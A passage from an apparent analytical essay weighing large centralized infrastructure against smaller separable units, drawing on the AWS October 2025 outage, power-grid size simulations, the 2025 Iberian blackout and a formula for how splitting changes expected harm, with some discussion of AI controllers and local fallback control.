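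Finally, a company with one control center has fewer places to guard than forty companies with one each, and it can afford guards and security engineers around the clock. Sagan has questioned whether more guards always make a nuclear site safer, partly because each new guard might help a thief. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, takes the problem seriously and cites interviews suggesting that extra security had harmed guards' work at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But he points out that this is only a reason for managers to think carefully about how many guards to use, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

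In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) applies the Berkeley research to AI. He argues that in high-risk work, the people and the AI system together must behave as a high reliability organization. In his view, the software should watch for anomalies in its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one does less damage, and be able to halt operations when it detects overconfidence or inattention in the team.

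Dietterich also says that nobody should use AI where the organization around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all its alarms. He thinks a police force could manage this by having staff check every alarm, but that an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed. If he is right, an operator needs enough skilled people to question its AI system's output, which favors larger operators but does not require every operator to use the same system.

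An AI controller's view of the whole system may be incomplete, as an episode on the carrier Carl Vinson suggests. The Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG, which could work as planned only if people entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. No such description existed, and much of the knowledge was in the crew's heads. Rochlin and colleagues thought collecting it would have been nearly impossible without a special effort. An AI controller could learn some of this from sensor data, but it would still miss whatever the sensors do not measure, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

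### What AI does on real infrastructure

An AI system that advises engineers carries a different risk from one that operates equipment by itself. In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that analyzes equipment outage reports for the operator's engineers. As long as Genie only advises, its mistakes affect the grid only if a person acts on them.

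Google's data centers moved from AI advice on cooling to direct AI control several years earlier. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time.

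Google presented this mainly as a way to save energy, so we cannot tell from its results whether AI control prevents serious failures. There is still no good public evidence that an AI controller has made a grid, a water system or a data center fail less often. Amazon has published a much fuller record of software that acts on infrastructure without waiting for a person. Amazon does not describe that software as AI, but the record shows how central automation behaves, and how it can fail, at a very large scale.

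### Do large operators fail less often?

A fair test would compare how often large and small operators fail at the same task over the same period. Dulac and colleagues ask for this kind of measurement instead of a list of reputable organizations. For computing, it would mean running similar programs on a cloud service and on companies' own servers, and counting the hours each program was down.

Good comparisons of the reliability of cloud services and companies' own servers are missing. Cloud failures are much easier to count than failures in a company's own server room. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises a public report after any event with broad and significant effects on customers, and it keeps each report available for at least five years. A firm whose own server breaks down has little reason to tell anyone. News coverage therefore makes cloud services look worse by comparison than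 they are, but Amazon's reports leave out smaller faults that also affect its customers.

The list does show that big failures recur. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how a fault in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, affected other services in its US-East region in September 2015. The October 2025 outage also began with DynamoDB.

Large and small electricity and water companies would be hard to compare even with complete records. A town utility may have short lines and few storms, while a large company may serve mountains and forests. If the town's customers lose power for fewer minutes a year, geography could explain the whole difference. Security is even harder to compare, because operators keep many breaches secret and attackers may prefer larger targets.

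Large operators plausibly fail less often because they can afford better protection, but this has largely not been measured. Union Carbide and FirstEnergy show that large operators do not always spend the money on that protection.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS, which rents computing power and storage to other companies, is a hard case for the argument that large systems are safer, because it has the specialist staff, backups and testing that the argument calls for. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, much of AWS stopped working properly in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular region. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

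AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the disruption to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. To use DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in this directory and gets the addresses of machines that pass its request to a server. Amazon maintains hundreds of thousands of directory entries for DynamoDB and changes them often, so it automates the work. One program, the Planner, writes plans for which machines each entry should point to, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry them out. Amazon runs the copies independently in three groups of data centers so that the work can continue if one fails.

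The fault arose from the timing of two Enactors:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but it met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. The second Enactor then began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
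4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date and did not prevent this.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, although it was now the one in use. The entry became empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB.
6. The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it by hand.

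This failure closely fits Perrow's description of a normal accident. A delay, a check and a clean-up, each harmless alone, combined in a way that Amazon's engineers had not foreseen. The failure also fits Sagan's warning about redundancy. Amazon had added extra Enactors to make the system more resilient, and the fault could not have happened with only one.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2 uses a management program that must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and those checks relied on DynamoDB. As the checks failed, the program lost its claim on more and more physical servers and could not start new virtual ones on them.

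When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to reclaim all these servers at once. There were so many that its attempts expired before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the program had recovered by 5:28 a.m.

That created a backlog in another system, which sends new virtual servers their network settings. Some servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks then removed healthy equipment from service as faulty, returned it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back.

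| Service | What went wrong for customers | Time from first to last problem |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Programs could not open new connections to the database | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| EC2 | New virtual servers failed to start or to connect | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| Network Load Balancer | Some connections to applications failed | 8 hours 39 minutes |
| Lambda, which runs short programs on request | Errors and delays | 14 hours 24 minutes |
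| Connect, which runs call centers | Callers heard busy tones or silence | 13 hours 24 minutes |
| Redshift, for data analysis | Some customers could not query their data | 28 hours 18 minutes |

Several of these services worked part of the time. Converge Digest reported that more than 75 Amazon services were affected. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed.

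Some of the damage reached beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because the software checked those logins in Virginia. For almost three hours, customers also could not open support cases. Amazon's support site had switched to another region as planned, but a related system sent it invalid information that locked legitimate users out.

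Other barriers held, so the outage was much smaller than a failure of all of Amazon's cloud. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they fell out of sync with Virginia for a while. According to InfoQ, the outage set off a debate about whether customers should spread their work across regions or leave public clouds altogether.

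### Judging frequency and severity together

A defender of large systems can reply that a major outage should be judged alongside the years without one. A customer who lost service for the full fourteen and a half hours, and had no other trouble that year, would still have had working service for 99.83 percent of the year's 8,760 hours. A company that runs its own server would do better only if the server was down for less than fourteen and a half hours a year. Many small companies might struggle to manage that, although no one can know how many without the missing comparisons.

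Amazon's response also shows an advantage of central control. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add new protections. One company could deal with the problem everywhere at once, whereas thousands of separate operators would each have had to hear of it, understand it and fix it. The drawback is that Amazon was apparently running the same flawed software all over the world.

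But the percentage measures only how often and for how long one customer loses service. Suppose a thousand companies each lose service for fourteen and a half hours a year. If they fail on different days, customers can usually turn to a competitor, and repair crews can deal with a few breakdowns at a time. If all thousand fail together, the total hours lost are the same, but customers have no competitor to turn to, and the harm may be much more than a thousand times that of one failure.

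How reliable a large operator must be to justify concentration depends on what it controls. Most of Amazon's customers lost time and sales, and engineers could restore the deleted directory entry, but they could not have reversed a chlorine release. A large operator of a chemical plant or a grid would therefore need a much lower failure rate than a cloud service to justify the same degree of concentration, and nobody has yet shown that central AI control can achieve it.

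## The case for systems that are linked but can be separated

A large system lets its parts share spare capacity, while a set of small ones limits how many people a single failure can affect. Supporters of a middle position try to keep both advantages by limiting the connections between parts and making each part able to separate quickly and run alone when another fails. In ordinary times, the parts would stay connected. Homer-Dixon and Wolfe argued for something close to this in *The Matrix of Our Troubles*, within days of the 2003 blackout. They wanted looser links within essential networks, more buffers and more local energy production, and they accepted some loss of efficiency in return.

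The hard part is deciding how much connection to keep. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from simulated power grids.

### The best size for a power grid

In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) used a computer model called OPA to find out whether a grid can become too large. OPA represents a grid as a set of nodes, where generators and customers connect, and the transmission lines between them. Demand grows by 0.005 percent a day, or about 1.8 percent a year. The model adds generating capacity when the reserve runs low, and after each blackout it strengthens the lines involved.

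A blackout in the model develops in four steps:

1. Demand varies at random from day to day, and each line has a small chance of failing by accident.
2. When a line fails, the model rearranges generation to serve as many customers as the remaining lines allow.
3. This may push other lines to their limits. Each overloaded line then fails with a fixed probability.
4. If any of them fail, the model rearranges generation again, and it repeats the process until no more lines fail. The demand that the grid had to drop is the size of the blackout.

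The researchers built artificial grids of 100 to 1,600 nodes and compared each larger grid with a group of separate 100-node grids of the same total size. The largest comparison was one 1,600-node grid against sixteen 100-node grids.

The sixteen small grids had more blackouts than the 1,600-node grid, because each had fewer generators and fewer routes for power when demand jumped. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both cases. But very large blackouts were practically impossible in the small grids, where the probability of a blackout fell exponentially with its size. In the large grid, the probability followed a power law, which falls much more slowly, so a much larger share of its blackouts were very large.

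To weigh these against each other, the researchers multiplied the probability of each blackout by its cost, which they defined as the power lost times the length of the blackout. They had no data on length, so they assumed it grows in proportion to the power lost. The cost therefore rises with the square of the power lost, so a blackout twice as large counts as four times as bad. They then divided the large grid's total risk by that of the small grids and took the best grid size to be the one with the lowest ratio.

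| Probability that an overloaded line fails | Best size of grid, in nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.075 | 230 |
| 0.037 | 332 |
| 0.028 | 449 |
| 0.018 | 656 |
| 0.009 | 1,895 |

The best size grows as the lines become more reliable. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest grid in the simulations had 1,600 nodes.

*Is the Power Grid too Big?* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher, AIP Publishing, quotes Newman as putting the best size at 500 to 700 nodes. The model falls far short of justifying a split of the western US grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes, into the roughly 27 separate grids this range implies. Newman's range fits only one level of reliability in the table, at which an overloaded line fails about one time in fifty. The number of nodes in a real grid also depends on how much detail engineers include when they map it. The simulated grids were uniform,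 while real ones have crowded cities and long empty stretches.

OPA also uses a simplified power flow model that leaves out changes in voltage, so it could not have simulated the Iberian blackout of 2025, in which voltage was the main problem.

The assumption about how harm grows with the size of a blackout matters most. The small grids had more blackouts and lost about the same share of demand in each, so they lost more power overall. If harm rose in proportion to the power lost, the large grid would have suffered less of it. Newman gives large blackouts extra weight because they take longer to repair, since utilities cannot borrow crews from neighbors that have also lost power. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how fast the harm grows.

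The paper does not discuss AI either, but its table suggests how AI control could change the best size. If an AI controller relieved overloads quickly enough to cut the chance of an overloaded line failing from 0.018 to 0.009, the best size would almost triple. If the controller's mistakes instead doubled that chance from 0.037 to about 0.075, the best size would fall by nearly a third. On this inference, AI would justify larger grids if it stopped overloads from becoming outages, and smaller ones if it added faults. But the accidents that start a blackout in OPA strike each line separately. A faulty AI controller could disable many lines at once, and the table can't be used to estimate the best size in that case.

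Grid engineers do not seem to have replied to the paper directly, although Fairley, in *Time to Rightsize the Grid?*, noted that it questions a basic principle of their work. One possible objection, from a column in the trade publication RTO Insider, is that more than 90 percent of customer outages start on local distribution lines. Splitting up the long-distance grid would not prevent these. But a fault on a local line usually affects few people, and Carreras and his colleagues were concerned with the rare failures that affect millions.

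*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) presents a model in which the probability of very large blackouts depends on the sizes of cities. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a blackout in one of them affects a huge number of people. Strengthening the network helps only modestly in this model, and local generation and storage that supply people during a blackout may do far more good. If the model is right, splitting a grid would help less than OPA implies, because the largest city would still be in one of the pieces.

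### A few links between separate grids

Carreras and his colleagues compared fully connected grids with completely separate ones, and suggested at the end of their paper that weakly connected regions might combine the advantages of both. Three years earlier, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) had tested a similar idea with a much simpler model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*.

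Their model treats load as grains of sand that fall on nodes at random. A node with more grains than it can hold topples and passes one grain to each of its neighbors, which may then topple as well. The researchers used two networks of 2,000 nodes and varied the chance that a node in one had a link to the other.

With almost no links, each network had to absorb its own cascades. As the chance of a link rose from 0.001 to 0.075, which gave about 150 links in all, cascades that toppled more than half of a network became about 70 percent less frequent. Some of the load moved into the neighboring network, which usually absorbed it. But when the researchers added more links, large cascades became more frequent again, because cascades from the neighboring network could enter easily and load that had left could return. Each new link also let the system hold more load, so a cascade had more load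 to spread.

Because of this last effect, the largest cascades across both networks combined grew as the number of links rose, even though each network became safer by itself. To check the cause, the researchers replaced lines inside each network with links between the two, keeping the total the same, and the largest combined cascades hardly grew. For real grids, this suggests that links are less dangerous if companies keep them for emergencies than if they use them to run the whole system closer to its limits, which was also Perrow's complaint about long-distance trade.

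The owners of two grids may also want different numbers of links. When two networks differed in capacity, the weaker one did best with a link probability of about 0.05 and the stronger one with about 0.3. An owner who cared mostly about small, frequent failures would want no links, since isolation made those rarest, but isolation would make the large failures worse.

Brummitt and his colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight lines between them. Adding eight more lines made the largest cascades in one of the grids smaller, so the two grids probably had too few lines between them. But the model ignores the physical laws that determine how electricity flows, so it is not a sound basis for deciding how many lines to build. It does give a clear reason why an intermediate number might be best.

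### Ways to separate

Even when parts of a grid can run alone, engineers still have to split it in the right place and at the right time. Islanding means separating part of a grid so that it runs alone while the rest has failed. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes deliberate islanding as a last resort for preventing a general collapse. Engineers have to recognize when nothing else will save the grid and choose boundaries that confine the original fault to one island and let the others run steadily. Splitting the grid too early may cut off customers unnecessarily, while waiting too long may give the fault time to cross the boundary.

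A region that separates from the grid can no longer draw power from its neighbors. *Planning-Stage Assessment of Battery-Supported Regional Islanding* (2026) estimates the effect for South Australia by modeling the region with and without its connections. Separation increased the energy that customers went without by 4.1 percent in 2035 and by 10.1 percent in 2046. The number of hours with a shortage was the same with or without the connections, at 14 in 2035 and 15 in 2046, but separation made the shortages deeper. These figures are for complete separation. A region that separated only in emergencies would lose its neighbors' power only during those hours, although an emergency might well come when power was already short.

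A microgrid does the same thing on a much smaller scale, such as for a village or a hospital. It has its own generation and storage and can maintain its own voltage and frequency, so it can keep running when the main grid fails. Ordinary rooftop solar panels usually cannot do this. Strategic Energy, a trade publication, explains that their inverters follow the main grid's voltage and frequency and shut down for safety when it fails.

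Cloud companies can similarly divide a service into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and database, and serves a fixed group of customers. If a company has twenty equal cells, a fault that stays inside one affects 5 percent of its customers. The company can also install an update in one cell and watch for problems before updating the next. But if the cells share the component that directs customers to the right cell, its failure can affect all of them.

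Amazon's regions are much larger divisions of the same kind. They mostly contained the October 2025 outage, but the shared Redshift login check spread part of it to other regions.

The control layer needs boundaries too. An AI system might coordinate a whole region while simpler controllers at each substation keep the equipment within safe limits. If the central system lost contact with the substations or began sending dangerous instructions, these controllers could carry on without it. They would run the grid less efficiently, but they would only need to do so for a short time.

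*Modular Control of Discrete Event System* (2025) gives some support for local control. In simulated grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes, blackouts were smaller when separate controllers each managed part of the grid, and smaller still when emergency controls were added. Central control took longer to act, and the delay could let a cascade spread. A fast central AI system might shorten that delay in ordinary conditions, but it would still depend on communications that may fail in an emergency.

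### What happened when European grids separated

Most of continental Europe shares one synchronized grid. Its generators turn in step and produce alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic equipment then restores the balance by disconnecting some customers, which engineers call load shedding.

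This grid has split several times, with different results. *SPARC* (2026), which models how grid failures reach data facilities, notes that three islands formed in 2006 and all kept power after shedding load. Italy lost power after it separated in 2003, and so did Spain and Portugal in 2025.

The grid also split in two in January 2021. According to ENTSO-E (2021), the association of Europe's transmission operators, quick coordination prevented any major effect on consumers. CEENERGYNEWS reported that the operators handled this split better than the one in 2006, partly because of lessons from 2006 and the binding EU rules that followed.

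Six months later, on 24 July 2021, the Iberian Peninsula's power grid separated from the rest of continental Europe's. ENTSO-E's *Outage of French Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021 update* (2021) reports that Spain had been importing 2,500 megawatts from France just before the incident, so the separation left it short of power. The frequency fell to 48.65 Hz. Automatic equipment in Spain disconnected 1,995 megawatts of hydroelectric pumps and about 3,068 megawatts of other demand. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), from the EU's agency for energy regulators, says the separation lasted about an hour and the defense plans worked properly. Some customers lost power, but the peninsula's grid kept running on its own.

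### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The peninsula separated again on 28 April 2025, and this time all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The cause was too much voltage, the electrical pressure on the lines. Power stations help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work.

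In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the European grid began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These measures also raised the voltage, because lines that carry less power tend to run at a higher voltage.

At 12:32 p.m., large renewable plants began to reduce their output, by about 500 megawatts in total. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to what they produced, so as their output fell they absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected itself, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Plants producing 727 megawatts near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and others producing 928 megawatts followed within two seconds. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power and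 raised the voltage again. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more, but operators had to switch them on by hand and did not have time.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and two seconds later all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. A direct-current line to France kept carrying power at a fixed rate until it disconnected at 12:33:24.

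The separation kept the power on for almost everyone outside the peninsula. A small area of France had a brief disruption, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) adds that the voltage problem stayed mostly within Iberia, while changes in frequency spread across the continent.

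Separation did not prevent the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. In 2021 the peninsula had lost its imports but was otherwise working, and shedding load could correct the shortage. In 2025 it had already lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation before it separated, and more plants were disconnecting. Its load-shedding equipment worked as intended, but it was designed mainly for falling frequency. Shedding load may even have made the high voltage worse, since it leaves the lines carrying less power.

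Splitting the grid within the peninsula might have spared Portugal the blackout. No generators in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18, only a second before the whole peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. But Portugal would have had to separate from Spain while its own generators were still running normally, and nobody has shown that it could then have balanced its supply and demand.

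Some people drew the opposite lesson, that grids need stronger connections. The day after the blackout, Electrical Review's *Spain blackout highlights vulnerability of ‘island’ grids* (2025) quoted the energy analyst Jean-Paul Harreman warning about grids that are isolated or on peninsulas. Stronger links to France might have helped Iberia stay synchronized for longer, but the investigation later identified voltage control inside Spain as the central problem. It is not clear that more cross-border lines would have fixed that.

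The blackout was in some ways a normal accident, since a standard remedy for one problem worsened another and several weaknesses combined within seconds. But UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research center, says the conditions should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. Spain's grid operator had identified the weakness in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Better voltage control could have prevented the blackout without changing the size of the grid.

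### Running alone and starting again

Local generation helped people during the blackout only where it could run without the grid. Energy Connects' *Why Spain’s Rooftop Solar Owners Weren’t Spared From the Blackout* (2025) describes an apartment building near Madrid whose residents shared 200 solar panels. They lost power with everyone else, because their panels were connected directly to the grid.

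ESS News' *ZGR battery system kept one Spanish village powered during major Iberian blackout* reports that a 250-kilowatt-hour battery supplied the roughly 200 residents of San Vicente del Monte, in northern Spain, for more than five hours. That is an average of at most 50 kilowatts, or about 250 watts per person. The account comes from trade press and credits the battery's manufacturer, and a small village is much easier to supply than a city. Still, it shows that a local system can stay on during a national blackout if its owners have equipped it to run alone.

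How long a local system can run alone matters as much as whether it can separate, because batteries run down. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that the share of Portuguese mobile users with no service rose from under 0.1 percent before the blackout to more than 10 percent within two hours. By late evening, as batteries and generators ran out, more than 60 percent of users in the worst-affected areas had no service.

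The recovery from the blackout showed why the links are worth keeping. Operators tried to restart parts of Spain from local power stations and then connect them to one another. These attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalucía, and the operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. They also used the lines to France and Morocco. Without outside connections, the peninsula would have had to rely entirely on local restarts, many of which failed. Even with these connections, Spain's transmission grid was not fully back until about four o'clock the next morning. CIMNE, a Spanish research center, argues that microgrids could speed up this kind of recovery by first running on their own, but the blackout did not test this on a large scale.

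Spain had also never fully tested its restoration process, according to its competition regulator. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator wants the grid operator to exercise more control over the power stations responsible for restarting the system. Companies that rely on local controllers to take over from a central AI system would need similar tests, periodically disconnecting the central system for long enough to find out whether the local controllers and their staff can manage without it.

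## Whether splitting a target reduces total harm

In simulations by Carreras and his colleagues, sixteen small grids had more blackouts than one large grid, but almost none of those blackouts were huge. Whether splitting the grid reduces total harm depends on how much more often the small grids fail and how fast harm grows with the size of a failure. The same is true of chemical tanks, data centers and anything else that people can build as one large unit or several small ones.

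### A formula for splitting

Suppose a unit of size S has a probability p of failing in any year, and a failure does harm proportional to S^a. Doubling the unit's size doubles the harm from a failure if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The expected harm, or long-run average per year, is then proportional to p × S^a.

Now split the unit into n equal parts that fail independently, each with probability p′. Each part has size S/n, so its expected harm is p′ × (S/n)^a, and all n parts together have an expected harm of n × p′ × (S/n)^a. Dividing this by the original p × S^a shows how much splitting changes the average:

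(p′/p) × n^(1−a)

Splitting reduces average harm when this factor is below 1, that is, when each small unit fails less than n^(a−1) times as often as the large one did.

If a chemical site has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would injure 1,600 people, it injures 16 people a year on average. If the owner replaces it with sixteen sites, each with a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would injure 100 people, the average is still 16. Here a is 1 and p′ equals p, so the factor is 1.

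Splitting the site changes only the spread of outcomes. The large site typically goes decades without an accident, then has one that injures 1,600 people in a day. The small sites have at least one accident in about 15 percent of years and two or more in about 1 percent, but it is practically impossible for all sixteen to fail in the same year. The standard deviation of annual injuries, a measure of how far a typical year lies from the average, falls from about 159 to about 40.

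Some people would prefer the small sites for this reason alone. *Resilience in Energy Strategy*, an essay from the American energy research institute RMI, argues that a country that cannot tolerate very large failures should reduce the scale of its energy systems. But if a town's hospitals can treat 100 injured people in a night and not 1,600, a larger share of the injured will die in the large accident, so harm already grows faster than the size of the accident.

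If harm grows with the square of a site's size, splitting one site into sixteen equal sites cuts the average total harm to one-sixteenth, provided each small site fails as often as the large one would. Splitting would increase the average total harm only if each small site failed more than sixteen times as often as the large one. The table shows how strongly this result depends on the exponent.

| Exponent a | Average harm after splitting into 16, if small units fail as often as the large one | How many times as often each small unit can fail before splitting backfires |
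|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.5 times as much | 0.4 |
| 1 | The same | 1 |
| 1.5 | One-quarter | 4 |
| 2 | One-sixteenth | 16 |

Nobody has good figures for how failure rates differ between large and small operators, but a sixteenfold difference would be very large. If the big site had an accident once a century, each small one would need to have one about every six years. A fourfold difference, or one accident every 25 years, is easier to believe, and it would cancel the benefit of splitting if a were 1.5.

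The formula assumes that the small units fail independently, since a fault that strikes all sixteen at once does as much harm as the failure of the original. It also assumes that each unit can work without the others. If a company spreads one computer system over sixteen sites and needs all of them running, any single failure stops the whole system, and the factor becomes (p′/p) × n. If each site is as reliable as the original, splitting the system multiplies the company's average losses by sixteen.

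### How fast harm grows

Repair work gives one reason to expect an exponent above 1. Suppose a utility's crew needs a day to restore power to one district. If sixteen districts fail at different times of the year, the crew can go to each one immediately, and customers lose sixteen district-days. If all sixteen fail together, the first district waits one day, the second waits two, and the last waits sixteen. The total is 136 district-days, or 8.5 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8.

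The utility could avoid most of this delay by borrowing crews from neighboring utilities, unless the blackout had reached them too. This was Newman's concern about large blackouts.

The benefit of splitting also depends on who controls the crew. If sixteen companies each kept one-sixteenth of a crew for its own use, every repair would take sixteen days. Customers would lose 256 district-days over the year, more than in the joint failure. Small companies therefore need an agreement to share crews, like the mutual help in the networks that Perrow admired.

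The slow recoveries in Spain and at Amazon in 2025 also suggest that harm often grows faster than size. But neither case provides a value for the exponent, and the square law in the grid simulations was an assumption.

The clearest recent example comes from AWS in Bahrain. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each with one or more data centers. After Iranian drones damaged AWS sites in the Gulf, Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that losing one data center would matter little to Amazon because others in the zone could take over its work. He said losing several might leave too little capacity (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

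That damage affected one zone in Bahrain in March 2026. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did. In April a second zone was disrupted and the whole region became unavailable. According to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, AWS announced in September that it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had left there. It said the damage exceeded what its services, even those that run across several zones, were designed to withstand.

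In Bahrain, harm jumped when the second zone failed. After the first failure, customers could still copy their data and leave, but the second made the loss permanent for those who remained. A single exponent describes such a jump poorly. The jump is still a strong reason to keep failures small enough that some backups remain.

The time between the failures also mattered. If both zones had failed on the same day in March, customers would have had no time to leave, and many more would have depended on backups they had already made elsewhere. Separate sites can reduce harm by failing at different times, even if all of them eventually fail.

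Harm from an explosion can grow more slowly than the energy released. By a standard engineering rule, the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area damaged grows with the energy to the two-thirds power. Splitting one large tank into sixteen equal small ones, each as likely to explode as the original, would therefore endanger about 2.5 times as much ground on average. If people lived evenly across that ground, the split would also injure more of them on average.

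But people are not spread evenly around tanks. If the large tank's blast could damage houses 1,000 meters away, a tank one-sixteenth the size could damage them only out to about 400 meters. If the nearest houses were 500 meters away, the small tanks would not threaten them. For explosives and poisons, then, the distance to the nearest homes can matter more than the total quantity.

Perrow often recommended distance and smaller stocks together. In Communications of the ACM, he complains about telecommunication "hotels," windowless city buildings full of network equipment that keep large stores of diesel fuel. He wants them smaller and farther away. He also describes an oil company that failed to secure its storage tanks before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and made 18,000 homes uninhabitable. He asks whether those tanks had to be in a residential part of New Orleans.

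### Whether the risk only moves elsewhere

A 2008 American Scientist review of Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* argues that lowering the density of people or infrastructure would transfer risk to other places, other parts of the economy or other times rather than reduce vulnerability. The reviewer thinks Perrow's remedy ignores the old settlement patterns and job locations that lead people and businesses to gather where they do. The reviewer also complains that Perrow never defines vulnerability, so readers cannot tell whether he means danger to people, organizations or infrastructure. *Risky business*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, takes nearly the opposite view, that only reducing vulnerability beforehand offers any hope of substantially limiting a catastrophe.

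Moving a risk leaves total harm unchanged only if the new place is as likely to suffer a disaster as the old one and harm grows no faster than size. Perrow thought people could rebuild New Orleans on higher ground at a third of its former size, with fewer and safer levees, and that it would still be one of the country's largest ports. The effect on total harm would depend partly on where the other residents went. Those who moved to the Florida coast would exchange one hurricane risk for another, as American Scientist's objection suggests, but those who moved well inland would escape most of their flood risk.

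Perrow's proposal for Miami addresses one of the causes that the reviewer says he ignores. He would shrink the city by charging residents the full, unsubsidized price of insurance. This would shift a cost from taxpayers to homeowners, and some poorer homeowners might be unable to pay it. But it would also give people a reason to build somewhere safer, so it could reduce the total danger.

Chlorine is a better test because it can be traced from the factory to the customer. Water and sewage works use it to kill germs, and they can buy it as a liquefied gas or as bleach, which is sodium hypochlorite dissolved in water. A leaking tank of liquefied chlorine releases a heavy cloud that can drift for miles near the ground. Spilled bleach is corrosive, but most of it stays where it falls.

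When the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington switched from chlorine gas to bleach in 2001, its workers, its neighbors and people living along the railroad that had brought the gas clearly became safer. It is hard to say how much safer. Perrow cites an official estimate that an accident with chlorine rail cars could put a million people at risk, but in his book he says up to seven million.

Manufacturers usually make bleach by combining chlorine with caustic soda, so they still need the chlorine. How much risk moves elsewhere depends on where they make the bleach. If they make it next to the plant that produces the chlorine, the gas travels through a short pipe instead of going by rail. The people near that plant already lived beside a large quantity of chlorine, so the change adds little to their danger unless the plant expands.

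When a bleach maker instead buys its chlorine by rail, the tank cars still run, but to another town. If the company supplies many waterworks, it may store more chlorine than any of them did and become a larger target than the ones removed. Its neighbors then become less safe as the waterworks' neighbors become safer, which is the kind of transfer the American Scientist review describes.

Bleach also requires many more deliveries. A gallon of the usual industrial strength provides about a pound of chlorine, so replacing the contents of one 90-ton rail car takes around 180,000 gallons, or 36 truckloads of 5,000 gallons each. More trucks mean more road accidents. At each delivery, a driver could also connect the hose to the wrong tank, and bleach gives off chlorine gas when it mixes with acid. These accidents will happen more often than rail car leaks, but an overturned bleach truck cannot spread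 a deadly cloud of gas across a city.

A waterworks can avoid most of the transfer by making weak bleach on site from salt, water and electricity, so nobody has to ship chlorine to it. The process gives off hydrogen, which the staff must vent safely, and it makes the water supply more dependent on the power supply.

Replacing chlorine gas can therefore greatly reduce the total danger, so the objection that lower density only moves risk is too sweeping. But a regulator who inspected only the waterworks would record the same improvement whether the danger had disappeared or moved to a bleach factory in the next state. To tell the difference, the regulator would have to trace the chlorine back to where it was made.

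### When an attacker chooses the target

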